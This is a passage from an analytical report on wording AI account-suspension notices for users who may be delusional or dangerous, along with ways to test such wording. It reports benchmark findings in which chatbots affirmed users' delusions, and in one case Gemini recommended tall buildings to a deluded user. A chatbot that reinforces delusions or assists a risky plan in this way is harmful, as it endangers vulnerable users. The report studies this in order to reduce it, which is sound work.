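> We have received your appeal. A reviewer who took no part in the suspension will read it and the conversation of 27 August. We will email you our decision by 5 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, 2 September. You don't need to send anything else.

OpenAI's version warned of delays, but a refusal arrived the same day. The draft includes "possibly sooner" so that a quick answer won't seem unusual. It also replaces "investigation" with a description of what someone will read.

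### If the flag was right

> We have rejected your appeal, and your account will stay closed. A reviewer who took no part in the suspension read the conversation of 27 August and your explanation. In that conversation you asked for help filling a building with poisonous gas. We don't allow this, whatever the reason for asking. Our reviews check only whether an account followed our rules, not whether anyone's ideas are right. We will look at this decision again only if you send new information about that conversation or we find a mistake ourselves. We will read anything else you send about the decision, but we won't reply. We have refunded the rest of this month's subscription.

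The first sentence gives the outcome, and the second paragraph contains one reason and no argument. The phrase "whatever the reason for asking" lets OpenAI refuse without accusing him of planning a murder, an accusation it may not be able to support. OpenAI used similar wording in October 2026, when it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

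The sentence about finality is the hardest to get right. OpenAI told the man in the Doe case that it would consider no more appeals, then reversed its decision the next day. The doctoral student in *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error* also describes getting a "final decision" almost immediately after the ban and an admission of error some hours later. When a company overturns a decision it called final, the natural inference is that someone important stepped in, which a user with grandiose beliefs can take as confirmation of them.

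A company should therefore call a decision final only if it won't reopen it. The draft rules out another appeal by the user but admits that OpenAI might find its own mistake, so he has been told that a later reversal is possible. A persistent user will try to use that possibility to get his case reopened. Limiting new information to the flagged conversation at least gives staff a clear reason not to answer if he sends a folder of papers about breathing.

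The promise to keep reading matters for safety, because a later message could contain a threat.

### If the flag was wrong and nothing else is worrying

Suppose the account had belonged to a midwife who was writing about sleep apnea in pregnancy. OpenAI rejected her appeal, then discovered its mistake.

> Your ChatGPT account and Pro subscription are working again. We suspended your account by mistake, and we are sorry. On 27 August our automated system marked your conversation about babies' oxygen supply as a request for help with weapons. The conversation had nothing to do with weapons, as you explained in your appeal, and we were wrong to reject that appeal. We have removed the mark from your account and refunded a week's payment. We review only whether an account followed our rules, not whether anyone's ideas are right. If something still isn't working, you can reply to this email and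 a person will help you.

This version withdraws the accusation as well as the penalty, which OpenAI's email of 29 August did not clearly do. It apologizes for two named errors, the flag and the rejected appeal, and leaves out the phrase "any inconvenience".

Someone has to check that the account and the subscription both work before sending the first sentence. The user who posted *Account Deactivated* was promised restored access in July 2026 but never got it.

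OpenAI has shown that it can write about these things separately. After a fault led it to wrongly suspend some accounts in June 2026, OpenAI said on its status page that it had restored access and was still "working through related subscription and credit impacts". Similar wording would have been much better for the man in the Doe case than a promise of "uninterrupted access".

The emails to individual users seem to have been less informative. The student who posted *Account Suspension Appeal* wrote that many people caught in the June fault had received the message "we incorrectly deactivated your account". If a fault affected many accounts, the email should say so. A user who knows that thousands of other people got the same apology has little reason to treat it as a comment on his own work.

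### The sentence about ideas

Both decision emails contain the line "Our reviews check only whether an account followed our rules, not whether anyone's ideas are right." This is meant to keep a reinstatement from looking like an endorsement, and a refusal from looking like an attempt to suppress a discovery.

An obvious objection to this line is that it sounds odd. A midwife who has never claimed to have discovered anything may wonder why OpenAI is bringing up her ideas. But it would be worse to send the line only to users OpenAI suspected of being deluded, because they would compare emails and work out what it meant. A user who had thought there was a 50% chance that the company had secretly judged them to be ill could then be certain of it after reading the line.

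If everyone receives the sentence, users can't learn anything about themselves from it, and their estimate stays at 50%. Comparing emails would then help, since they would find the same line in a stranger's email about a location ban. The sentence would still be slightly strange, but most people skim standard wording. OpenAI already publishes general statements of this kind on its help page, which says that a warning doesn't by itself mean an account is suspended and that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to permanent closure.

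"We did not assess your research" would work for the man in the Doe case but would be untrue for the security researcher who lost an account after analyzing a television. A reviewer would have had to look at that research to decide whether it broke the rules, but would not have had to decide whether it was correct.

Despite the sentence, a determined reader could ask which department does check whether ideas are right. An employee can answer that OpenAI doesn't offer this. The line seems worth including, mainly because it is true and easy to add, but it has less evidence behind it than any other part of these drafts.

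### If the flag was wrong but someone may be at risk

Even if the weapons flag was a mistake, the complaint in the Doe case says that by 31 August the man had sent OpenAI a report scoring a named woman's behavior. A perfectly worded apology would not have made Doe safer, because he would still have had the tool he was using to write about her. OpenAI first had to decide whether he should have access at all, and that required a person to review more than the flag.

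The review depends heavily on what the company asks that person to look for. A reviewer asked only whether a conversation concerns weapons could correctly answer no and restore the account. In April 2026 OpenAI described a broader review, in which trained staff consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They refer serious cases for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It may do so even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time.

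The decision should be different when a user may be delusional but shows no sign of danger. Believing that you have cured sleep apnea breaks no rule, and a company that locked people out for strange beliefs would also lock out novelists and a few real inventors. The company should restore the user's account and send the same email as in the midwife's case. But the user would be returning to a chatbot that may have reinforced the belief, and only changes to the chatbot's replies can address that.

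When the danger is unclear, a temporary suspension gives staff time to assess it. OpenAI has recently used this option more. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

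The next draft assumes that OpenAI restored the account on 29 August with an explanation like the midwife's, and then received the report about Doe and the man's email about life and death. It is a reply to that email, which he sent after OpenAI had advised him about logging in.

> We have read your recent emails. We are suspending your account while our safety team reviews the report you sent us, which scores a named person's behavior. We don't allow people to use ChatGPT for that. We will email you our decision by 5 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, 5 September. The suspension is separate from the weapons flag, which was our mistake. You asked for credit, and we have refunded the days you lost. You wrote that this is a matter of life or death. If anyone is in danger now, please call 911. If you would like to talk to someone, you can call or text 988 at any time. We can't phone you, but a person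 will read your reply.

988 is a US crisis line. The email includes the number because of what he wrote, so OpenAI doesn't need to suggest that he is ill or explain how it reached that conclusion. The email also doesn't confirm that his papers save lives.

The rewritten notice bases the suspension entirely on material he sent himself. In November the evidence came from Doe, so a notice that mentioned a complaint would have identified her as the source. Even this version could lead him to blame her. Someone trained in assessing threats should therefore decide whether to send it, whether to warn her first and whether to call the police. Those decisions shouldn't fall to an ordinary support agent and can't be written into a template.

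### Making the sentences true

The drafts replace OpenAI's phrase "carefully reviewing" with specific details, which are harder to send by accident. A template could have blanks for the date of the conversation, what it contained and who read it, and the software could block the email until the reviewer had filled them in.

Staff also need to answer everything the user wrote. An agent who had first listed the man's requests and noted his report about Doe would have been less likely to reply only with advice about logging in.

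That is easier if support and safety staff work from the same record. Doe sent her report to both teams, but according to Moghaddas the reply came from the support address. If the person who signed it "Jomar" could see only her email, they could not have known that OpenAI had suspended the same man 11 weeks earlier. Steven Adler found a similar gap in Allan Brooks's case. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had software that could detect the problem, but that its signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

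A support agent eventually replied to the doctoral student on the public forum, then closed the thread and moved everything to one numbered ticket to avoid duplicate conversations. OpenAI could use a single ticket from the first appeal, before a user has received two contradictory emails.

Support inboxes can also reveal problems that a company isn't looking for. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. A New York Times article excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* reports that these emails were among the first signs of trouble. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

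### Other proposals

Adler's advice, as *AI craziness mitigation efforts* summarizes it, includes having support staff on call who can respond with the proper context. The drafts depend on such staff, since four of the five promise that a person will read something.

OpenAI has begun to combine restrictions with offers of help in another area. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. The drafts are more cautious and offer a crisis line only when what the user wrote suggests they need one.

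Morrin and colleagues have proposed a "self-authored anchoring message", which a person writes while well and the chatbot displays if they later seem to be losing touch with reality (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). This avoids the main weakness of a company's email, because a user who distrusts OpenAI may still trust their own words. The user has also agreed to the message in advance. But it can only help people who know they are at risk, and a man who believed he was a "level 10 in sanity" would probably not have written one.

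A trusted friend might reach someone like him. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose someone for the company to notify when the user may need more support. Many people would choose their partner. If the man in the Doe case had chosen Doe while they were together, OpenAI might have sent news of his condition to the woman he was stalking. That could have warned her or drawn her back into contact with him.

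## Testing the wording: simulated users, patient panels and live trials

The rewritten emails rely on guesses about how people with delusions would read them. A company could check those guesses in stages. It could first try drafts on simulated users, because a bad draft can't hurt them, and then show the better ones to people who have recovered from psychosis, before randomizing which version real users receive.

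### Testing chatbots on simulated users

Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard tests, of how chatbots reply to users with delusions. The three described here don't include enforcement messages, but a company could borrow their methods.

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, tested eight models on 16 conversations that a clinician on the team had written. In each one, the user sends 12 fixed messages, gradually becomes deluded and finally asks for help with something harmful. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the user states the belief and the plan openly and one in which the user hides them behind ordinary requests. In one of the hidden versions, when a user who thought the world was sending them signals said they needed a "much higher perspective" and asked which tall buildings in London were open to the public, Gemini 2.5 Flash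 recommended several.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 2 if it agreed with the delusion or built on it, and 1 if it did neither. The average was 0.91, which Au Yeung and colleagues describe as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. But the average and its standard deviation (0.88) imply that the models challenged the delusion more often than they confirmed it, in about 44% of turns against 35%, though 35% is still alarming. The models did worse when the user hid the belief (an average of 1.07, against 0.76 when the user stated it openly), and they suggested outside help in only 37% of the turns where it was relevant.

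*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long, from the real chat logs described earlier, covering 18 of the 19 people. The model under test replies to each user message, but the researchers then return to the original transcript. The model's reply never changes what the user says next, so every model is tested on the same history.

The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviors, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 86% of their scored replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 16%, and one version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. Some of the improvement is only apparent, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed these behaviors in only 50% of replies when they ran it again. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation history raised the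 rate by about four percentage points.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a model play the user live. They built 30 personas from 40 public cases and ran each in two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. This produced 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. When the persona talked about harming themselves or others, one of those smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, suggested help in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. The delusion probably caused this difference, since the distress was the same in both versions.

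None of the 30 personas had a persecutory delusion. That is a serious gap for anyone testing suspension notices, because users with persecutory delusions are the most likely to see a suspension as an attack.

### Adapting the method to an email

All three benchmarks score the chatbot and use the user's messages only to provoke it. A test of an email has to score how the simulated user interprets it instead, so any flaw in the simulation directly affects the result.

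A company could still borrow the matched pairs. It would write two personas with the same life and the same suspension, one of them with a delusion, and give each a long chat history. It would show each persona one of two emails, then ask why the email came and what the persona will do next. Raters would score the answers without knowing which email the persona had read. The company is looking for sentences that only the deluded persona misreads, since a sentence that both misread is simply unclear.

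The personas should vary in more than their beliefs. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 real cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender and income. Its psychosis scenarios are based on a four-stage clinical model, from early warning signs to a state resembling schizophrenia. A company could use the same stages to check whether an email that reassures someone with a vague suspicion also works for someone who is certain.

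Simulation is better suited to testing how chatbots explain these emails. Researchers could take a fixed chat history, add a message in which the user pastes in a suspension notice and asks what it really means, and score the chatbot's reply. Because this tests a real chatbot, the result depends much less on whether a model can imitate a patient. The company should also test its competitors' chatbots, since someone locked out of ChatGPT may well ask Gemini.

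### Why a simulated patient may mislead

Models that play patients tend to play an average one. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares the answers of 17 models with those of real people on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, trauma and other problems. Real people with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated ones did. On a depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, while the models did so for 0% to 4.5%, giving the patient a little of nearly every symptom.

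Researchers told healthy students to fake an injury for money, and the students gave more realistic answers than any of the models. This suggests that pretending alone doesn't explain why the models' answers were less realistic.

An average patient is a poor test reader because a company worries most about unusual interpretations. A model told to act paranoid may find a plot in every draft, so the company couldn't tell a good email from a bad one. Or the model may have learned from its training data which emails experts consider reassuring, and react accordingly.

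Simulated patients also recover too fast. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with people in conversations about depression, some of which were acted. More than 40% of the people kept going over the same problems throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated patients started moving on by about the third. Testing emails on simulated patients will therefore make almost any polite wording look effective.

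A model playing a patient is usually cooperative and truthful, according to *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026). *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing among the most common problems with these simulations. But a real user who believes a company is watching him may tell it nothing, or write a polite appeal while planning something else.

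Better instructions help somewhat. *The Average Patient* reports that giving models a real person's symptom profile to put into words recovered half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Clinicians could also rate the personas before anyone uses them. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) includes a rating form that covers whether the patient reveals information at a believable pace and shows a realistic level of awareness of being ill.

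Simulated users are therefore a cheap way to find ambiguous sentences. A company shouldn't use them to estimate how many real people would misread an email, or to choose between two drafts that both seem reasonable.

### Asking people who have been ill

People who have recovered from psychosis can describe how they would have read an email when they were unwell. An interviewer could ask them to read a draft aloud, stop after each sentence and say what it means and who they think wrote it. Carers may remember what a relative did with letters from a bank or a hospital, and clinicians can point out risks that neither group has seen.

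Suicide prevention researchers already work this way. For *Implementation of caring contacts using patient feedback to reduce suicide‐related outcomes*, Steinberg, Amini and colleagues (2024) revised supportive messages with two psychiatric inpatients and 13 community members, then piloted the messages with 27 people who had just left the hospital. *Managed Care Updates of Subscriber Jail Release to Prompt Community Suicide Prevention* describes how 32 people in three online focus groups helped write letters for people leaving jail and explained how particular phrases affected them. *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* describes how people with lived experience in New Zealand helped design text messages for patients who had attempted suicide.

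Small panels can catch common problems but will probably miss rare ones. If one reader in ten would misread a sentence, a panel of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If one in a hundred would, the chance is 18%.

Recovered patients also differ from the readers a company worries about most. They have come to doubt their delusions, and they agreed to help a company test its emails, which someone who still thought the company was persecuting them probably wouldn't do.

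### A randomized vignette experiment

A vignette is a short story that participants read before answering questions. In this experiment, each participant would read about someone who believes they have made an important discovery and loses their chatbot account, then see one of several versions of the email, chosen at random. People who have had delusions could instead imagine receiving the email when they were ill, which would be more realistic but also more upsetting.

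The experiment should separate the effect of each wording change, which the Marburg experiment on imagined delusions couldn't do. A company could test four versions of an apology: one that names the error, one that includes the sentence about not judging ideas, one that does both, and one that does neither. Each participant's response then helps to test both changes.

Before starting, the researchers have to decide what would count as a bad result. These are possible questions and cutoffs:

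| Outcome | Question | Answer that counts against the email |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning for the belief | What does this email tell you about the discovery? | It proves the discovery is real, or that someone is suppressing it |
| Felt threat | How safe do you feel, from 0 to 10? | At least two points lower than before reading |
| Trust | Do you believe the reason the company gave? | No, the reason is a cover story |
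| Seeking help | Who would you talk to about this? | Nobody, or only a chatbot |
| Evading the ban | What would you do about the account? | Open another under a different name |

The first question should be open-ended, because a list of answers that includes "the company is suppressing my work" could put the idea into someone's head. Answers about trust need the most careful interpretation. A grandiose reader might trust a company more because they think it has recognized their genius, so the question asks about trust in the stated reason, not trust in general.

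When people say whether they would seek help or evade a ban, they are only stating intentions, and they often act differently. In a trial on the peer-support app Koko, only 22% of users in crisis said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Yet among users who said the app had wrongly judged them to be in crisis, 41% of those who answered a later survey said they had used a crisis service.

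A vignette experiment is affordable if it measures the outcome on a rating scale. About 175 people per group would be enough to detect a small to medium difference (d = 0.3) 80% of the time. Yes-or-no outcomes need many more people per group.

### The arithmetic of a live trial

Suppose 20% of deluded readers take the current apology as proof that they were right, and a new version would reduce this to 15%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then:

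(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the answers vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the trial is designed to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

A company that sends the emails to ordinary suspended users would have to include far more than 900 people to reach 900 with delusions. If the share is 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania among weekly users, each group would need about 1.3 million suspended users. Nobody has published the share among suspended users. It could be higher, because someone in a delusional spiral may send a huge number of strange messages, or lower, because many banned accounts belong to spammers.

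| Share of suspended users with delusions | Suspensions per group to detect a fall from 20% to 15% | Suspensions per group to detect a fall from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 1.3 million | 290,000 |
| 1% | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 18,000 | 4,000 |

At the rate Anthropic banned accounts in the first half of 2026, even the largest trial, with two groups of 1.3 million, would take about six weeks to fill. The difficulty is finding the 900 people in each group and getting them to answer. If only 41% replied to a survey, as in the Koko trial, each group would need about 3.1 million suspensions.

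The provider can't avoid the problem by surveying everyone and comparing the averages. Suppose 1% of the other users also say the apology proved them right, perhaps correctly. The new email would then reduce the overall share who say this from about 1.013% to 1.010%, and detecting such a small change would take nearly 130 million people per group.

Detection software would narrow the search, but like the hypothetical detector described earlier, it would probably flag mostly people who are well. The company would then need clinicians to interview everyone the software flagged.

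### Trials that have randomized messages to people in crisis

Psychiatrists have tested messages to vulnerable people in randomized trials for more than 50 years. Most of these trials test caring contacts, which are short, friendly messages that ask nothing of the recipient. In the original trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) followed 843 people who had left psychiatric hospitals in San Francisco and refused further treatment. Researchers wrote to 389 of them up to 24 times over five years and did not contact the other 454. One letter included the line "we hope things are going well for you."

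Over the five years, 15 people in the letter group (3.9%) and 21 in the other group (4.6%) died by suicide. The difference was statistically significant only for the first two years, and only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), which assumes that letters can't do harm. A two-sided test would give p of about 0.09. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back warmly, and 11 asked for the letters to stop.

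A much larger trial compared two versions of a letter, as a company would when testing its messages. In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) took 102,709 US veterans who had contacted a crisis line and randomly assigned them to get nine letters from either a clinician or a fellow veteran. In the year after contacting the line, 7.6% of the clinician group and 7.4% of the veteran group attempted suicide, a difference that chance could easily explain. Who signs a letter may matter less than complaint offices think, at least for suicide attempts.

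Reger and colleagues also compared recipients with callers who hadn't received letters. Suicide attempts were about equally common in the two groups (7.7% and 7.8%). After statistical adjustment, recipients were more likely to use mental health services, though this comparison wasn't randomized. The overall evidence on caring contacts is mixed but generally favorable, according to *One Size Does Not Fit All*.

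The Koko trial tested the messages most like enforcement messages, because an app sent them automatically after software flagged something the user wrote. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomized 39,450 users as they joined. Software and human moderators then identified 1,580 who seemed to be in crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. Those in the treatment group who weren't very likely to use one also got short answers to common worries, such as whether a helpline would send the police.

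Use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group, but only 652 people answered the follow-up survey. Those who didn't answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk, although this could be chance. In an email trial, the most frightened readers would probably also be less likely to answer.

These trials show that researchers can randomize messages to people in serious distress. But they measured suicidal behavior or the use of services, and none measured whether a message strengthened a delusion. A message that takes something away from the reader is also riskier than a caring letter, which is designed to be kind.

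### Consent when the participant may suspect an experiment

Getting consent for a live trial is unusually difficult. If a company secretly randomizes its emails and a user with a persecutory delusion finds out, they will learn that the company really was experimenting on them. Asking permission at the moment of suspension isn't much better, because the user has just lost their account and may think they have to agree to get it back.

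Earlier trials handled consent in different ways. Koko relied on terms of service that allowed it to share users' content for research. The veterans' trial didn't require consent because the US Department of Veterans Affairs classed it as an evaluation rather than research, but veterans could opt out, and 70 did. For *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) randomized patients first, then asked for consent only from those they offered extra help. The researchers didn't contact the others, who continued their usual care.

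That last design doesn't transfer directly, because every suspended user has to get some email. A company could instead invite all users, long before any suspension, to join a program that tests the wording of its notices. People who join will be more trusting than average, but they will have made the choice calmly. For everyone else, the company could announce that it compares versions of its notices and let people opt out of having their data analyzed.

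Terms of service alone are a weak basis for consent because few people read them. Motherboard reports that Koko later tried using AI to help users write supportive messages to each other, but abandoned this after a public controversy.

### Starting small and knowing when to stop

The company should only test messages it would be willing to send to everyone. It shouldn't write a deliberately vague or frightening email to see how users react. The current template is a fair comparison as long as outside reviewers agree that nobody yet knows which version is better.

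The trial could begin with low-stakes suspensions, such as those for using the service from an unsupported location, and move to more serious ones only after independent reviewers have looked at the results. Everyone should be able to reach a person, whichever email they get. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, a plan for an entirely online trial with 510 veterans and service members, similarly gives both groups access to support.

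If none of the first 3,000 recipients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in a thousand. Detecting a doubling of threats from one to two per thousand recipients would take about 23,500 people per group. The reviewers should therefore examine each serious incident individually rather than wait for a statistically significant difference. The company should agree in advance to pause the trial if the reviewers conclude that an email probably contributed to violence, a suicide attempt or a hospitalization.

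Users who have threatened someone or been reported for stalking should never enter the trial, and trained staff should choose their messages. A woman in Doe's position hasn't agreed to take part, yet she could be harmed if the email makes her stalker angrier. The safety team should be able to override the random assignment at any time, and researchers should count reports from people like her as possible harms.

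### What is feasible and what companies would have to publish

A company could run the simulated tests and convene a panel within weeks. It could also realistically run a vignette experiment with a few hundred people, though it would probably need help from several clinics to recruit enough people who have had delusions. The largest providers could run a live trial that measures whether an email reduces confusion, repeated appeals, threats or attempts to open new accounts. They probably could not test in a live trial whether the email strengthens delusions, unless users with delusions are much more common among suspended accounts than OpenAI's estimate suggests.

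A provider could learn more about that by having trained raters read a random sample of about 4,200 appeals. If 1% described persecution or a world-changing discovery, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. The raters couldn't tell who was ill, and people who appeal may differ from those who don't, but this would still be better than using an estimate for all ChatGPT users. Anthropic had 52,000 appeals in six months, which is more than enough for a sample of this size.

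Outsiders can't check any of this unless companies publish the exact wording of each template, the dates they used it, and how many suspensions, appeals and reversals followed. For a trial, a company would also have to register in advance the outcomes it will measure and its stopping rules, then report the results even if the new email made no difference, including how many people didn't respond and what harms occurred. It shouldn't publish individual replies, because a user who recognized their own words in a paper about delusions could reasonably feel watched.
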